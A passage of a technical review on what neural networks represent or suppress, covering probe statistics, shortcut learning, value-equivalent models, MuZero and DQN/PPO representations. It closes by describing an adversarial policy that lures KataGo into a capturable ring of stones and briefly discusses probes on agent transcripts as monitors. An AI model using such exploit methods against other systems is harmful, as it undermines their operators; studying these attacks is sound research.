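The timing of a probe may matter too. Chun and colleagues had a reasoning model work through nested true/false expressions and tracked each intermediate result in its activations. Linear probes could read a result long after the model had computed it. But the separation between activations for "true" and "false" peaked just before the model wrote the result, fell, and rose again when a later step needed it. They interpret this as a difference between information that is merely retrievable and information that is ready for processing.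 If they are right, a probe that succeeds at one point in a text does not show that the model could use the feature at that point.

### When a probe finds nothing

A claim of blindness usually rests on a probe that scored no better than chance. Suppose chance is 50% and the probe's true accuracy, over all the examples it could meet, is 55%. A researcher runs a one-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% probability of detecting the difference. The number of test examples needed is

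n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 616

or about 620. The figure 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power (the probability of detecting a real effect) at 80%. With only 100 examples, the probe has to get at least 59 right to pass the test, and a probe with a true accuracy of 55% does so only about a quarter of the time.

| True accuracy | Test examples for 80% power | Probability of detection with 100 examples |
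|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 3,900 | 10% |
| 55% | about 620 | 24% |
| 60% | about 150 | 62% |
| 70% | about 40 | 99% |

Whether 55% accuracy is useful depends on the purpose. A probe that is right 55% of the time, and always reports 55% confidence, gets less than 0.01 bits per example, which is of little use to a monitor judging a single case. But the network has not merged the two states, and a better readout might get much more information from the same activations.

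A probe's test score is more informative when reported with the highest true accuracy that the data still allow. If a probe gets 50 out of 100 right, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is about 58%. If it gets 1,000 out of 2,000 right, the limit is about 52%. These limits apply only to the trained probe that was tested, and one trained on more examples might do better.

Hai and Li describe another way a null result can mislead. In their example, an auditor tests whether a language model encodes gender. On sentence pairs that differ only in "he" or "she", her probe separates the two groups perfectly. On a corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model has an AUC of 0.70 (the probability that it scores a random example from one group higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance). On a hundred sentences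 with even fewer demographic markers, the AUC falls to 0.55, which she cannot distinguish from chance.

In their model, a fraction α of the examples in each group carry a marker, and the rest contain no information about the group. The activations of the marked examples form two bell-shaped clusters whose centres are s standard deviations apart. Take one example from each group. Both are marked with probability α², exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α), and if neither is marked the probe can only guess. The best possible AUC is therefore

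α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the clusters are very far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1. With α = 0.3 the best AUC is then 0.755, however obvious the markers are.

From this, Hai and Li derive the smallest fraction of marked examples at which a test can reliably detect a weak signal:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of test examples, and z₁ and z₂ are the 1.645 and 0.842 from the earlier calculation. With s = 1, about half the examples would have to carry the marker in a test of 100, but about 5% would be enough in a test of 10,000. Increasing the separation s beyond about 6 gives little further benefit, and a test on 300 examples still needs roughly 5 to 6% of them marked for even a 50% chance of detection.

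Hai and Li's theorem covers only tests that use AUC, so their abstract is too strong in describing this as a limit on any audit. Suppose 9 of 300 examples are marked, well below the threshold, and a probe trained on other data places all 9 at the extremes of its scores, each on the correct side. The probability that all 9 would fall on the correct side by chance is 1 in 512. A test based only on extreme scores could therefore succeed where one using AUC failed.

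The experiments covered four attributes (gender, race, religion and age) in six open-weight models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All 24 combinations had an AUC of 1.000 when every sentence was marked. With 30% marked and 300 examples, AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The formula predicted AUC across nine values of α with a median error of 0.015. On synthetic data, however, trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the threshold fraction, because the theory assumes the best possible probe.

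These experiments tested only explicit demographic words, mostly in older models, but the same dilution can affect any feature whose label comes from outside the text. For example, someone might label an agent's transcripts by whether its environment was compromised, even though most of them contain no trace of it. A probe trained on them could score near chance even if the agent's model represented every sign of compromise that did appear. Hai and Li recommend calling a null result below the threshold "underpowered", not "unbiased".

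A test can also detect a feature that isn't there. In one experiment on pure noise, a test that treated five re-splits of the same data as independent samples gave false alarms 22 to 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong layer or token. Abdelwahab and colleagues' probes scored close to 50% on the last token at the input layer of Llama-3-8B. That layer contained every word of the passage, but the last token's activations described only that token. When 30% of sentences were marked, the last layer was never the best in the two models Hai and Li scanned, and the best was often the first or second. Agarwal compared 19 ways of combining a passage's tokens into one vector. For concepts of medium difficulty, the best method beat using the last token alone by 0.04 to 0.11 AUC.

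### Linear and non-linear probes

When a linear probe fails, a more flexible one can work in principle, as the example with two matching activations shows, but it rarely helped in Hai and Li's experiments. They compared linear probes with small neural networks and kernel classifiers in 72 settings with 300 examples each. The neural networks scored a median of 0.015 AUC lower than linear probes and beat them by more than 0.005 in only four settings. Kernel classifiers scored 0.068 lower and never beat linear probes by more than 0.005. With so few examples, the more flexible probes mostly fitted noise.

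Agarwal's benchmark used a larger test, with 700 training passages for each answer and enough data to detect a difference of about 0.05 AUC. On five concepts (causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and density of negation), a linear probe and a two-layer network both stayed near chance, and the network did slightly to clearly worse than the probe. Agarwal concludes that the representation, rather than the choice of a linear probe, limits performance. However, the paper also lists legal formality and density of negation among the concepts where the network did better, so the evidence is clearer for causation, contrast and hedging.

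Even for those three, the result does not show that the language models are blind. Agarwal made the negative examples by removing or replacing the words that signalled the concept in the same passages, so a word search could probably distinguish many of the pairs. The probes received one vector for a whole passage, usually 300 to 500 tokens long, and a few words such as "because" may barely change that vector. Agarwal also tried weighting the tokens by their measured influence, but the results stayed near chance. The probe still received only one vector per passage, whereas the models can attend to each token separately.

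A direct check is to change the feature in the input and compare the model's outputs, including the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. If replacing "because" with "although" changes the predictions, the model registers that difference between the words, and a probe that found no difference missed it. If nothing changes, the next step is to use a better probe with more examples to find out whether the model failed to encode the difference or encoded it but doesn't use it.

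## Which input features supervised training suppresses

In supervised training, a network learns to predict labels from inputs paired with their correct labels. Researchers can run the same probes before and after training to see what happens to features that the labels don't depend on. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this in *What shapes feature representations?*, using artificial data whose features they controlled, and much later work builds on their results.

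### Shape, texture and colour

Each image in their Trifeature dataset showed one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They rendered 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images in all. A second dataset, Navon, had 3,250 images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter served as the shape and the small ones as the texture. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one target feature while the others varied independently of it. To check that a network had learned colour in general, for example, they validated it on images with shapes or textures absent from training.

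They then froze the network and trained linear probes on its upper layers to decode every feature, including those the network was not trained to classify. Chance accuracy was 14.3% on Trifeature, with seven values per feature, and 4.3% on Navon, with 23 letters.

Probes could recover much of the information before any training. In an AlexNet with random weights, a probe on the last convolutional layer recovered colour perfectly, and probes for shape and texture were less accurate but above chance. On Navon, probes on the same layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time. Training raised probe accuracy for the target feature wherever it was not already perfect, and lowered it for the other features. Accuracy for those other features stayed above chance in both networks, so training on colour, for example, made shape information harder to recover but did not remove it.

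### When two features predict the label

In real data, several features often predict the label at once. Hermann and Lampinen made a version of Trifeature in which shape and colour always went together (every triangle was red, for example), so a network could use either one. After training, probes could decode colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape much less accurately. In two of the upper layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training, although it predicted every label. When shape and texture went together, shape was easier to decode than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. Before training, colour was already the easiest feature to decode from both networks, followed by shape and then texture.

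The separation condition allows this, because a network that ignores shape incurs no penalty if no training image contains a red square. But the condition doesn't determine which feature the network will keep.

Hermann and Lampinen varied the probability that the second feature matched the target from 0.1, which meant no correlation, to 0.9. In AlexNet, suppression changed surprisingly little over most of this range. The second feature became slightly easier to read than in the untrained network only at 0.9.

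In all these cases, the target alone was enough for a perfect score. In another experiment, relying on an easy feature made the network less accurate. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature, which depended on whether two particular bits were equal. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did. They trained a small five-layer network on 256 examples. Even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one, although the hard feature was more often correct when the two disagreed.

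Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Non-linear probes trained on 2,048 examples did little better than linear ones. Yet probes could recover a single input bit about 80% of the time, even from a half of the input that did not predict the label. If the errors were independent, combining two such readings would correctly show whether the bits were equal only about 68% of the time. The network had therefore kept some information about the bits that determine the hard feature but had lost much of the information about the feature itself.

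### Removed or left alone

Hermann and Lampinen were responding to a dispute over whether deep networks compress away irrelevant information as they learn a task. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had argued in 2017 that they do. Saxe and colleagues disputed that this happens in general, and other groups had decoded features unrelated to the labels from trained image classifiers. The Trifeature results fall between these positions, because irrelevant features became harder to decode but were still partly decodable.

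Whether a feature appears suppressed also depends on how researchers measure it. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, studied a game in which players report the direction of a central bird and ignore the birds around it. They fitted one network to the choices and response times of each of 75 players, and trained another 75 networks just to give the right answer. In the fitted networks, the direction of the surrounding birds became easier to read through the early layers and somewhat harder in the later ones, where it was still quite readable. Individual units in the later layers carried much less information about it. Researchers would therefore find strong compression if they examined the units one at a time, but rather little if they probed the whole layer.

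The closer the activation directions for the central and surrounding birds were to perpendicular, the fewer extra errors a network made when the birds conflicted. How well a probe could decode the surrounding birds did not predict how much they disturbed the network's answers. In the networks trained only to answer correctly, the directions were even closer to perpendicular, and conflicting birds did not reduce accuracy. Yet probes on the last two convolutional layers decoded the surrounding birds about as well as in the fitted networks. Training can therefore stop a feature from affecting the answer while leaving it decodable.

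The two studies also use different baselines. Hermann and Lampinen compare a trained layer with the same layer before training, whereas Jaffe and colleagues mostly compare successive layers of a trained network. A feature can therefore count as suppressed against one baseline but not the other.

### Predictivity and availability

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that works on its training data but fails elsewhere. A standard example is classifying an animal by the background of the photograph. Many researchers attribute shortcuts to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their data with simple functions. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains them using two separate properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how well the feature predicts the training label, and availability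 is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Hermann and colleagues generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it equally often or less. They made the shortcut more available by strengthening its signal in the input. Some use of a shortcut is sensible if it adds information, so they defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best possible classifier. When the shortcut matched the label 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, shortcut bias grew as they added layers. Networks with non-linear units also had more bias than linear ones. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 similarly relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even if the square's colour was the better predictor.

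Availability can predict which features a network will prefer only if researchers measure it before training or set it by design. For example, they can measure how well a feature can be decoded from an untrained network, or choose how many pixels it covers. If availability only meant "whatever makes a network prefer a feature", it would explain nothing.

Which features training suppresses also depends on the network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for new activation functions, the non-linear rules that units apply to their inputs. The common ReLU function was close to the best they found for image classification, but functions that favoured more complex solutions did better on regression problems and tabular data. On data with shortcuts, different activation functions led networks to rely on different image features. A ranking of features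 by availability in one architecture may therefore not hold in another.

### How much data a complex feature needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way of compressing the labels. Someone who wants to send the labels of N examples to a person who already has the inputs can send a predictor and then the corrections to its predictions. The expected length of the message is

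total bits = L(p) + N × H(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe predictor p, and H(p) is the average number of bits per label needed for the corrections, which is the same log penalty as in the definition of usable information. A complex feature makes L larger and H smaller. It shortens the message once N exceeds

N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (H_simple − H_complex)

In an example with illustrative numbers, half the labels are "yes". A simple feature gives the right label 90% of the time and takes 50 bits to describe, while a complex feature gives the right label 99% of the time and takes 2,000 bits. If the predictors' confidence matches their accuracy, the corrections take 0.469 bits per label with the simple feature and 0.081 with the complex one. Without any feature, each label takes 1 bit.

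| Training examples | Total bits, no feature | Total bits, simple feature | Total bits, complex feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 73 | 2,004 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 519 | 2,081 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,395 | 2,404 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 9,430 | 3,616 |

The simple feature becomes worthwhile at about 94 examples, and the complex one overtakes it at 1,950 / 0.388, or about 5,020. If the simple feature were right only 80% of the time, the complex one would overtake it at about 3,040, so fewer examples are needed to displace a less accurate shortcut.

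If the complex feature helps in only 1 example in 100, and the two predictors do equally well on the rest, the average saving falls a hundredfold and the threshold rises to about 502,000 examples. On this account, a network can ignore a rare but informative feature, such as an unusual warning, for hundreds of thousands of training examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below 5 or not. In one setup, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its colour did so 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. In another setup, shape gave the right label only 85% of the time, and colour predicted the label only when combined with a column of pixels that showed which of two colour codes applied. To use that column, a network had to learn 100 pixel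 patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the pixel patterns as the data increased. Those patterns could fail in a new environment, so more data made the networks less robust.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all variations. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it compares only predictors that use separate features, but the networks switched gradually.

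To estimate L for a feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features and trained new networks on increasing amounts of data. They then added up how many more bits per label these networks needed than the final one. L is high if a network needs many examples to learn the feature.

### A test with parity features

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows why difficulty is measured this way, using experiments on parity. Each feature is a string of bits, about half of which matter, and its value depends on whether the number of ones among the bits that matter is odd or even. The network has to work out which bits matter. Longer strings make the feature less available, and noise in the labels makes it less predictive.

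A parity rule that depends on 11 of 22 input bits is one of 705,432 possible rules, so about 19.4 bits of information are enough to specify it. Each label the rule predicts correctly saves 1 bit compared with guessing, so by this measure the rule would be worth learning after 20 examples. But a simple fully connected network learned parities of up to 16 bits reliably from 8,000 examples, and needed ten times as many to reach 22 bits. The length of a feature's shortest description is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a network needs to learn it.

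One of Paren's results fits the description-length account well. He gave networks an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time and a second feature whose length and predictivity he varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both the fully connected network and a small transformer learned to use the better feature in every case.

Combining five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right gave less clear-cut results. With 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits, except when the weak features had only 2 bits each. Then the networks failed only when the perfect feature had 14 or more bits. With an endless supply of new examples, the fully connected network improved. The transformer often did worse, although the description-length account would predict that unlimited data makes the perfect feature worth learning.

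The transformer's problem was slow training. In 10,000 steps on a single 18-bit parity, it fitted 89% of its training labels with 8,000 examples but only 51% with 80,000. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 80,000-example task perfectly. Description length can therefore indicate whether a feature is worth learning, but not whether a given training run will find it. Paren's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because his transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network and a different learning rate.

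### Shortcuts as patterns that networks learn fast

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain shortcuts by the order in which training fits different patterns. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a function that gives, for any two inputs, how strongly a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data that training fits independently of one another, at least in the very wide networks to which the theory applies. With squared error, the share of a pattern's error that remains after training time t is

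e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. If a shortcut has ten times the eigenvalue of the core feature, then by the time training has removed 99% of the shortcut's error, about 63% of the core feature's error remains.

Lim and colleagues prove that in a linear network trained on clustered data, directions that point towards clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues. In Waterbirds, a common benchmark for shortcut learning, 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear against water, so the background dominates the largest clusters.

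A head start alone would not matter if the core feature caught up. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, the size of a cluster's weight in the trained network is

w = πm / (s² + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and s² is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1, and compare a cluster with 47.5% of the data to one with 2.5%. If s² is 0.5, the weights are about 0.49 and 0.05, so the larger cluster has roughly ten times the influence. If s² is zero, both weights are 1 and cluster size makes no difference. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

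This seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found no availability bias in their theory of linear networks. Lim and colleagues point out that the theory assumed very small variance. The two groups also measure different things. The formula for w describes the best linear fit to the training data under squared error, whereas Hermann and colleagues subtract the best classifier's reliance from their measure. Some of what Lim and colleagues call shortcut learning may therefore be a correct response to unbalanced data.

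Their evidence from realistic images is weak. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 already trained to classify ordinary photographs, and measured availability as the match between a set of labels and the top eigenfunctions. They chose the "shortcut labels" by hand after looking at the trained network's predictions. For Waterbirds, the shortcut label was "waterbird on water" against everything else. Its availability was 0.0153 ± 0.045 higher than the true label's over five runs, a range that includes zero, although they describe the difference as consistent. The network's predictions matched the shortcut label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. A test on digits with a small patch in the corner was cleaner, because they knew the shortcut from the start. Availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 to 49 pixels.

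### Prediction before training

| Approach | What researchers measure first | What they can then predict | Networks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability before training (Hermann and Lampinen) | Probe accuracy on the untrained network | Which of two equally predictive features the network will favour | AlexNet, ResNet-50 |
| Description length (Marty and colleagues) | How quickly networks learn each feature alone | The amount of data at which reliance switches | Small fully connected networks |
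| Eigenfunctions (Lim and colleagues) | How well each feature matches the kernel's top patterns | Which feature the network will learn faster | Two-layer networks, ResNet-18 |

All three approaches require someone to name the candidate features first. The description-length account has passed the most demanding test, because it predicted a number and the networks came close to it. But the prediction takes a lot of compute, since each estimate involves training many networks from scratch.

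The accounts can also explain older results, but this is much weaker evidence. For example, the network that preferred an 80% feature to a 90% one would have saved about 0.25 bits per label, or 65 bits over the 256 training examples, by switching to the hard feature. Description length explains the choice if the hard feature took over 65 more bits to learn, but nobody measured this. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers a different explanation, in which using the whole dataset for each training step favours shortcuts and using small batches favours core features. This explanation also fits, because Hermann and Lampinen had used the whole dataset at every step. Li and colleagues found that smaller batches reduced shortcut bias on coloured digits, but their theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts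 for the core feature and the shortcut.

These accounts mainly predict which feature a network will rely on, which doesn't determine what a probe could still read. In the experiment with strings of bits, the hard feature became unreadable when the network stopped using it. In the bird game, networks didn't use the surrounding birds, but a probe could still read those birds' direction. None of the accounts explains when to expect each outcome.

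None of these studies tests its account on a large pretrained language model. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn later, because the network has already learned much of the structure those features depend on, but they did not test this. If they are right, random weights are the wrong baseline for a model about to be fine-tuned, and it would be more natural to start by probing the pretrained model for the features in question. Even then, a feature that is easy to read in the pretrained model could be suppressed during fine-tuning in favor of one that is easier to read.

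## What reinforcement learning agents leave out

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards rather than the correct labels given to a supervised network, so it has to find out by trial and error which features of its environment affect the reward. At each step the environment is in some state, such as a position on a game board. The agent takes an action and receives a reward (a number, often zero), and the environment moves to another state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts 90% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps later counts 81% as much. Training searches for the policy with the highest values.

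Some agents also learn a model of their environment, which predicts the reward and the next state after each action, and they plan by trying out actions in the model. If the model is trained to predict states as accurately as possible, an agent that plays a video game might use much of its capacity to predict the background.

### Models that only have to get values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker requirement. To work out the values of a policy π, a planner can start with any guess v and repeatedly update it with the Bellman operator:

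T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action that π chooses in state s, r is the reward and S′ is the next state. The new estimate for a state is the expected reward plus the expected discounted old estimate for the next state. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions does equally well with either model, even if one is wrong about everything else.

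Suppose a machine has only two states, one with a green lamp and one with a red lamp. In either state, an agent can run the machine for a reward of 1 or leave it idle for 0. In one world the lamp never changes, and in another it switches colour at every step. If the agent always runs the machine and the discount factor is 0.9, both states have a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 in both worlds. A Bellman update gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 whichever colour comes next. For this policy and its value function, a model of the first world is therefore just as good in the second, even though it predicts the wrong colour at every step.

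The equivalence ends once the set includes a policy that reacts to the lamp.

| Policy and starting state | Value if the lamp never changes | Value if the lamp switches every step |
|---|---|---|
| Always run, from green or red | 10 | 10 |
| Run only on green, from green | 10 | 5.26 |
| Run only on green, from red | 0 | 4.74 |

Adding a function can have the same effect. Let v be 1 for green and 0 for red. If the agent runs the machine on green, the update gives 1.9 in the first world and 1 in the second.

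In general, as Grimm and colleagues prove, adding policies or functions can only narrow the set of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only a perfect model remains. The policies and functions have the same role as the tasks in the separation condition, since a model can drop any distinction that none of them depends on. The model can drop a great deal if there are only a few. In an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most

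|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

dimensions of the transition probabilities undetermined. With 100 states and 4 actions, a full description takes 39,600 numbers. Four policies and ten functions could still leave close to 36,000 of them free.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement further, so that a model only needs to give the right final values for each policy in a given set. The model may predict anything about a feature that doesn't affect those values for any policy in the set. The paper also proves that if a model gives the right values for every deterministic policy, planning with it produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment.

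That guarantee covers only the reward used during training. Suppose the red lamp means that the machine is overheating, and its owner later changes the reward for running it on red from 1 to −1. If the agent's model assumes the lamp never changes, the agent will expect a value of 10 starting from green, but if the real lamp switches every step, the best it can get is 5.26. The guarantee also requires the model to be right about policies such as running only on green, and a model that met this requirement would already have predicted the lamp correctly. In practice an agent trains on data from the policies it has followed, so it is worth knowing how accurate a real model is on other policies.

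### MuZero's learned model

DeepMind's program MuZero reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi while learning its own model of each game. It encodes the current state as a pattern of activations, then uses that pattern and a proposed action to predict the next pattern and the reward. It also predicts a value and a policy from each pattern. Training compares the rewards, values and policies predicted for several steps ahead with what happened in play and with the results of MuZero's search. It never compares a predicted pattern with the next screen or board. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training objective is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

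*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the discounted reward that MuZero's model predicts for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions actually earn. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and tested the predictions from states that the agents reached in play.

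For an agent's own policy, the model's error was close to zero over short horizons and grew with the number of steps. The tests covered horizons of up to 10 steps (5 in Breakout), the same lengths used to train MuZero's model. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

The agent's model was less accurate on unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. calculated the model's error for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games, and found larger errors on sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also saved each agent at several points in training and tested each saved model on the agent's policies from other points. Models were most accurate on the policy from the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps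 because of the shorter horizon.

These errors limit planning. MuZero's search favours actions that its policy network rates as likely. He and colleagues removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike, and used the model alone to estimate values instead of MuZero's value network. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than search with the true rules. With the guidance restored, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the guidance kept the search on action sequences where the model made smaller errors.

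The study measured only errors in predicted reward, in three fairly simple environments without randomness, so it can't show which features of the screen the model had dropped. It suggests that value equivalence holds only approximately in practice, and mainly for policies close to those the agent has followed. Such a model would therefore be least accurate when used to predict what would happen if the agent did something unusual.

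### The same maze, two learning methods

Many agents have no separate model of their environment, but their networks still represent some states as more alike than others. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) tested whether the learning method affects which states are represented as alike.

They start from theories of when two states are interchangeable. Under bisimulation, states s and t are equivalent if, for every action a,

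r(s, a) = r(t, a) and Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′)

P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and each sum runs over the states s′ in one group of equivalent states. The condition must hold for every group, so the same action must earn the same reward in both states and, for each group, have the same probability of leading there from either state.

Bisimulation misses some obvious symmetries. Take a grid of four squares with the goal at the top right. An agent at the top left reaches the goal by moving right, and one at the bottom right reaches it by moving up. These two squares are mirror images, but they aren't bisimilar because the same action has different results. An MDP homomorphism (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal name for an environment with states, actions and rewards) solves this by relabelling the actions as well. A symmetry g has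 to satisfy

P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), g(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), g(a))

Reflecting the grid across its diagonal swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". Treating squares that match under this reflection as one reduces the four squares to three. Halvagal and colleagues call such matching states MDP symmetric. They contrast this with policy symmetry, where two states only need to share the same best action.

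Two agents were trained on a simulated version of a maze built for mice in earlier research, in which reaching the goal takes six choices, each between two paths. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to predict the value of each action and takes the one with the highest predicted value. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, and learns to predict values only to make those adjustments less noisy. Both networks received the same images of the maze from above and had the same layers up to the output. Both agents learned to solve the maze consistently.

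Halvagal and colleagues then recorded each network's activations in every state, subtracted the average and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of states, which is 1 if two activation patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In DQN, MDP-symmetric states were much more alike than states in general, while states that shared only a best action were not. PPO showed the reverse. In both cases, the similarity emerged before the agent's performance peaked.

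Only 2.4% of all pairs were MDP symmetric, while 30% shared a best action. Of the pairs that shared a best action, 5% were also MDP symmetric, so the overlap is too small to explain PPO's result. But 62% of the MDP-symmetric pairs shared a best action, about twice the rate for all pairs. If PPO simply grouped states by action, the MDP-symmetric pairs should have been somewhat more alike than average, and they were not. Halvagal and colleagues don't explain this.

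DQN and PPO also get their data differently. DQN learns from a store of old experience, and PPO only from what its current policy does. As a control, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third method, Deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but uses current experience like PPO. On a smaller maze, its representation resembled DQN's, which suggests that the difference between DQN and PPO comes from the objective rather than the source of the data. The control is imperfect because SARSA also got a reward adjusted for distance to the goal, and the paper doesn't mention the same adjustment for the other two.

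They found a similar but weaker contrast in Cart Pole and the Atari game Pong, where they compared states with their mirror images. Mirrored states were more alike than random pairs only in DQN, and the difference was slight in Pong.

A network can tell two states apart even when their similarity is high. DQN must have done so for at least most of the 38% of MDP-symmetric pairs with different best actions, because it could not have solved the maze otherwise. Probes might recover many of the distinctions that look weak in a similarity score, but the study didn't train any. MDP-symmetric states in this maze also have equal values, so DQN may have grouped states by value without detecting the symmetry itself.

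Still, two agents solved the same task equally well but organised its states differently, so the task alone doesn't predict what an agent will play down. The training objective is a better predictor. A state near the goal and one far from it can have the same best action but different values. DQN has to predict those values, whereas PPO's policy needs only the action. PPO also predicts values through the same shared layers, but it did so less accurately than DQN, and the training signal from the policy apparently dominated.

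### Transfer to another game

Features that a network gives little weight in one task may matter in the next. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer and trained them on a second game. They used Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong. Breakout and Space Invaders have left-right mirror symmetry, while Pong has top-bottom mirror symmetry. The table gives the score at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

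| Second game | First game | DQN, second game only | DQN, after first game | PPO, second game only | PPO, after first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
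| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

After earlier training on another game, DQN scored higher in five of the six cases, though one gain was negligible, and PPO scored higher in one. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that DQN carried over the mirror symmetry. They point out that its largest gain came between the two games with the same direction of symmetry, and its one clear failure between games with different directions. But the direction also changes from Breakout to Pong, where DQN improved. With three runs each, many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, and say it could be tested causally by training PPO with an added objective that rewards the symmetry.

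They also gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model, the maze as a text description. States with the same best action had similar activations in all six formats. MDP-symmetric states had clearly similar activations only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, and to a lesser extent when it listed the connections in order. This similarity largely disappeared when the same connections were listed in random order. So the wording of a task can affect which states a language model represents as alike, even when the information is the same.

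### Situations that matter but hardly ever occur

An agent can also miss something that affects its reward if it rarely comes up in training. The best-documented case is in Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, known as a cyclic group, and then capture the ring.

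The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of a game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

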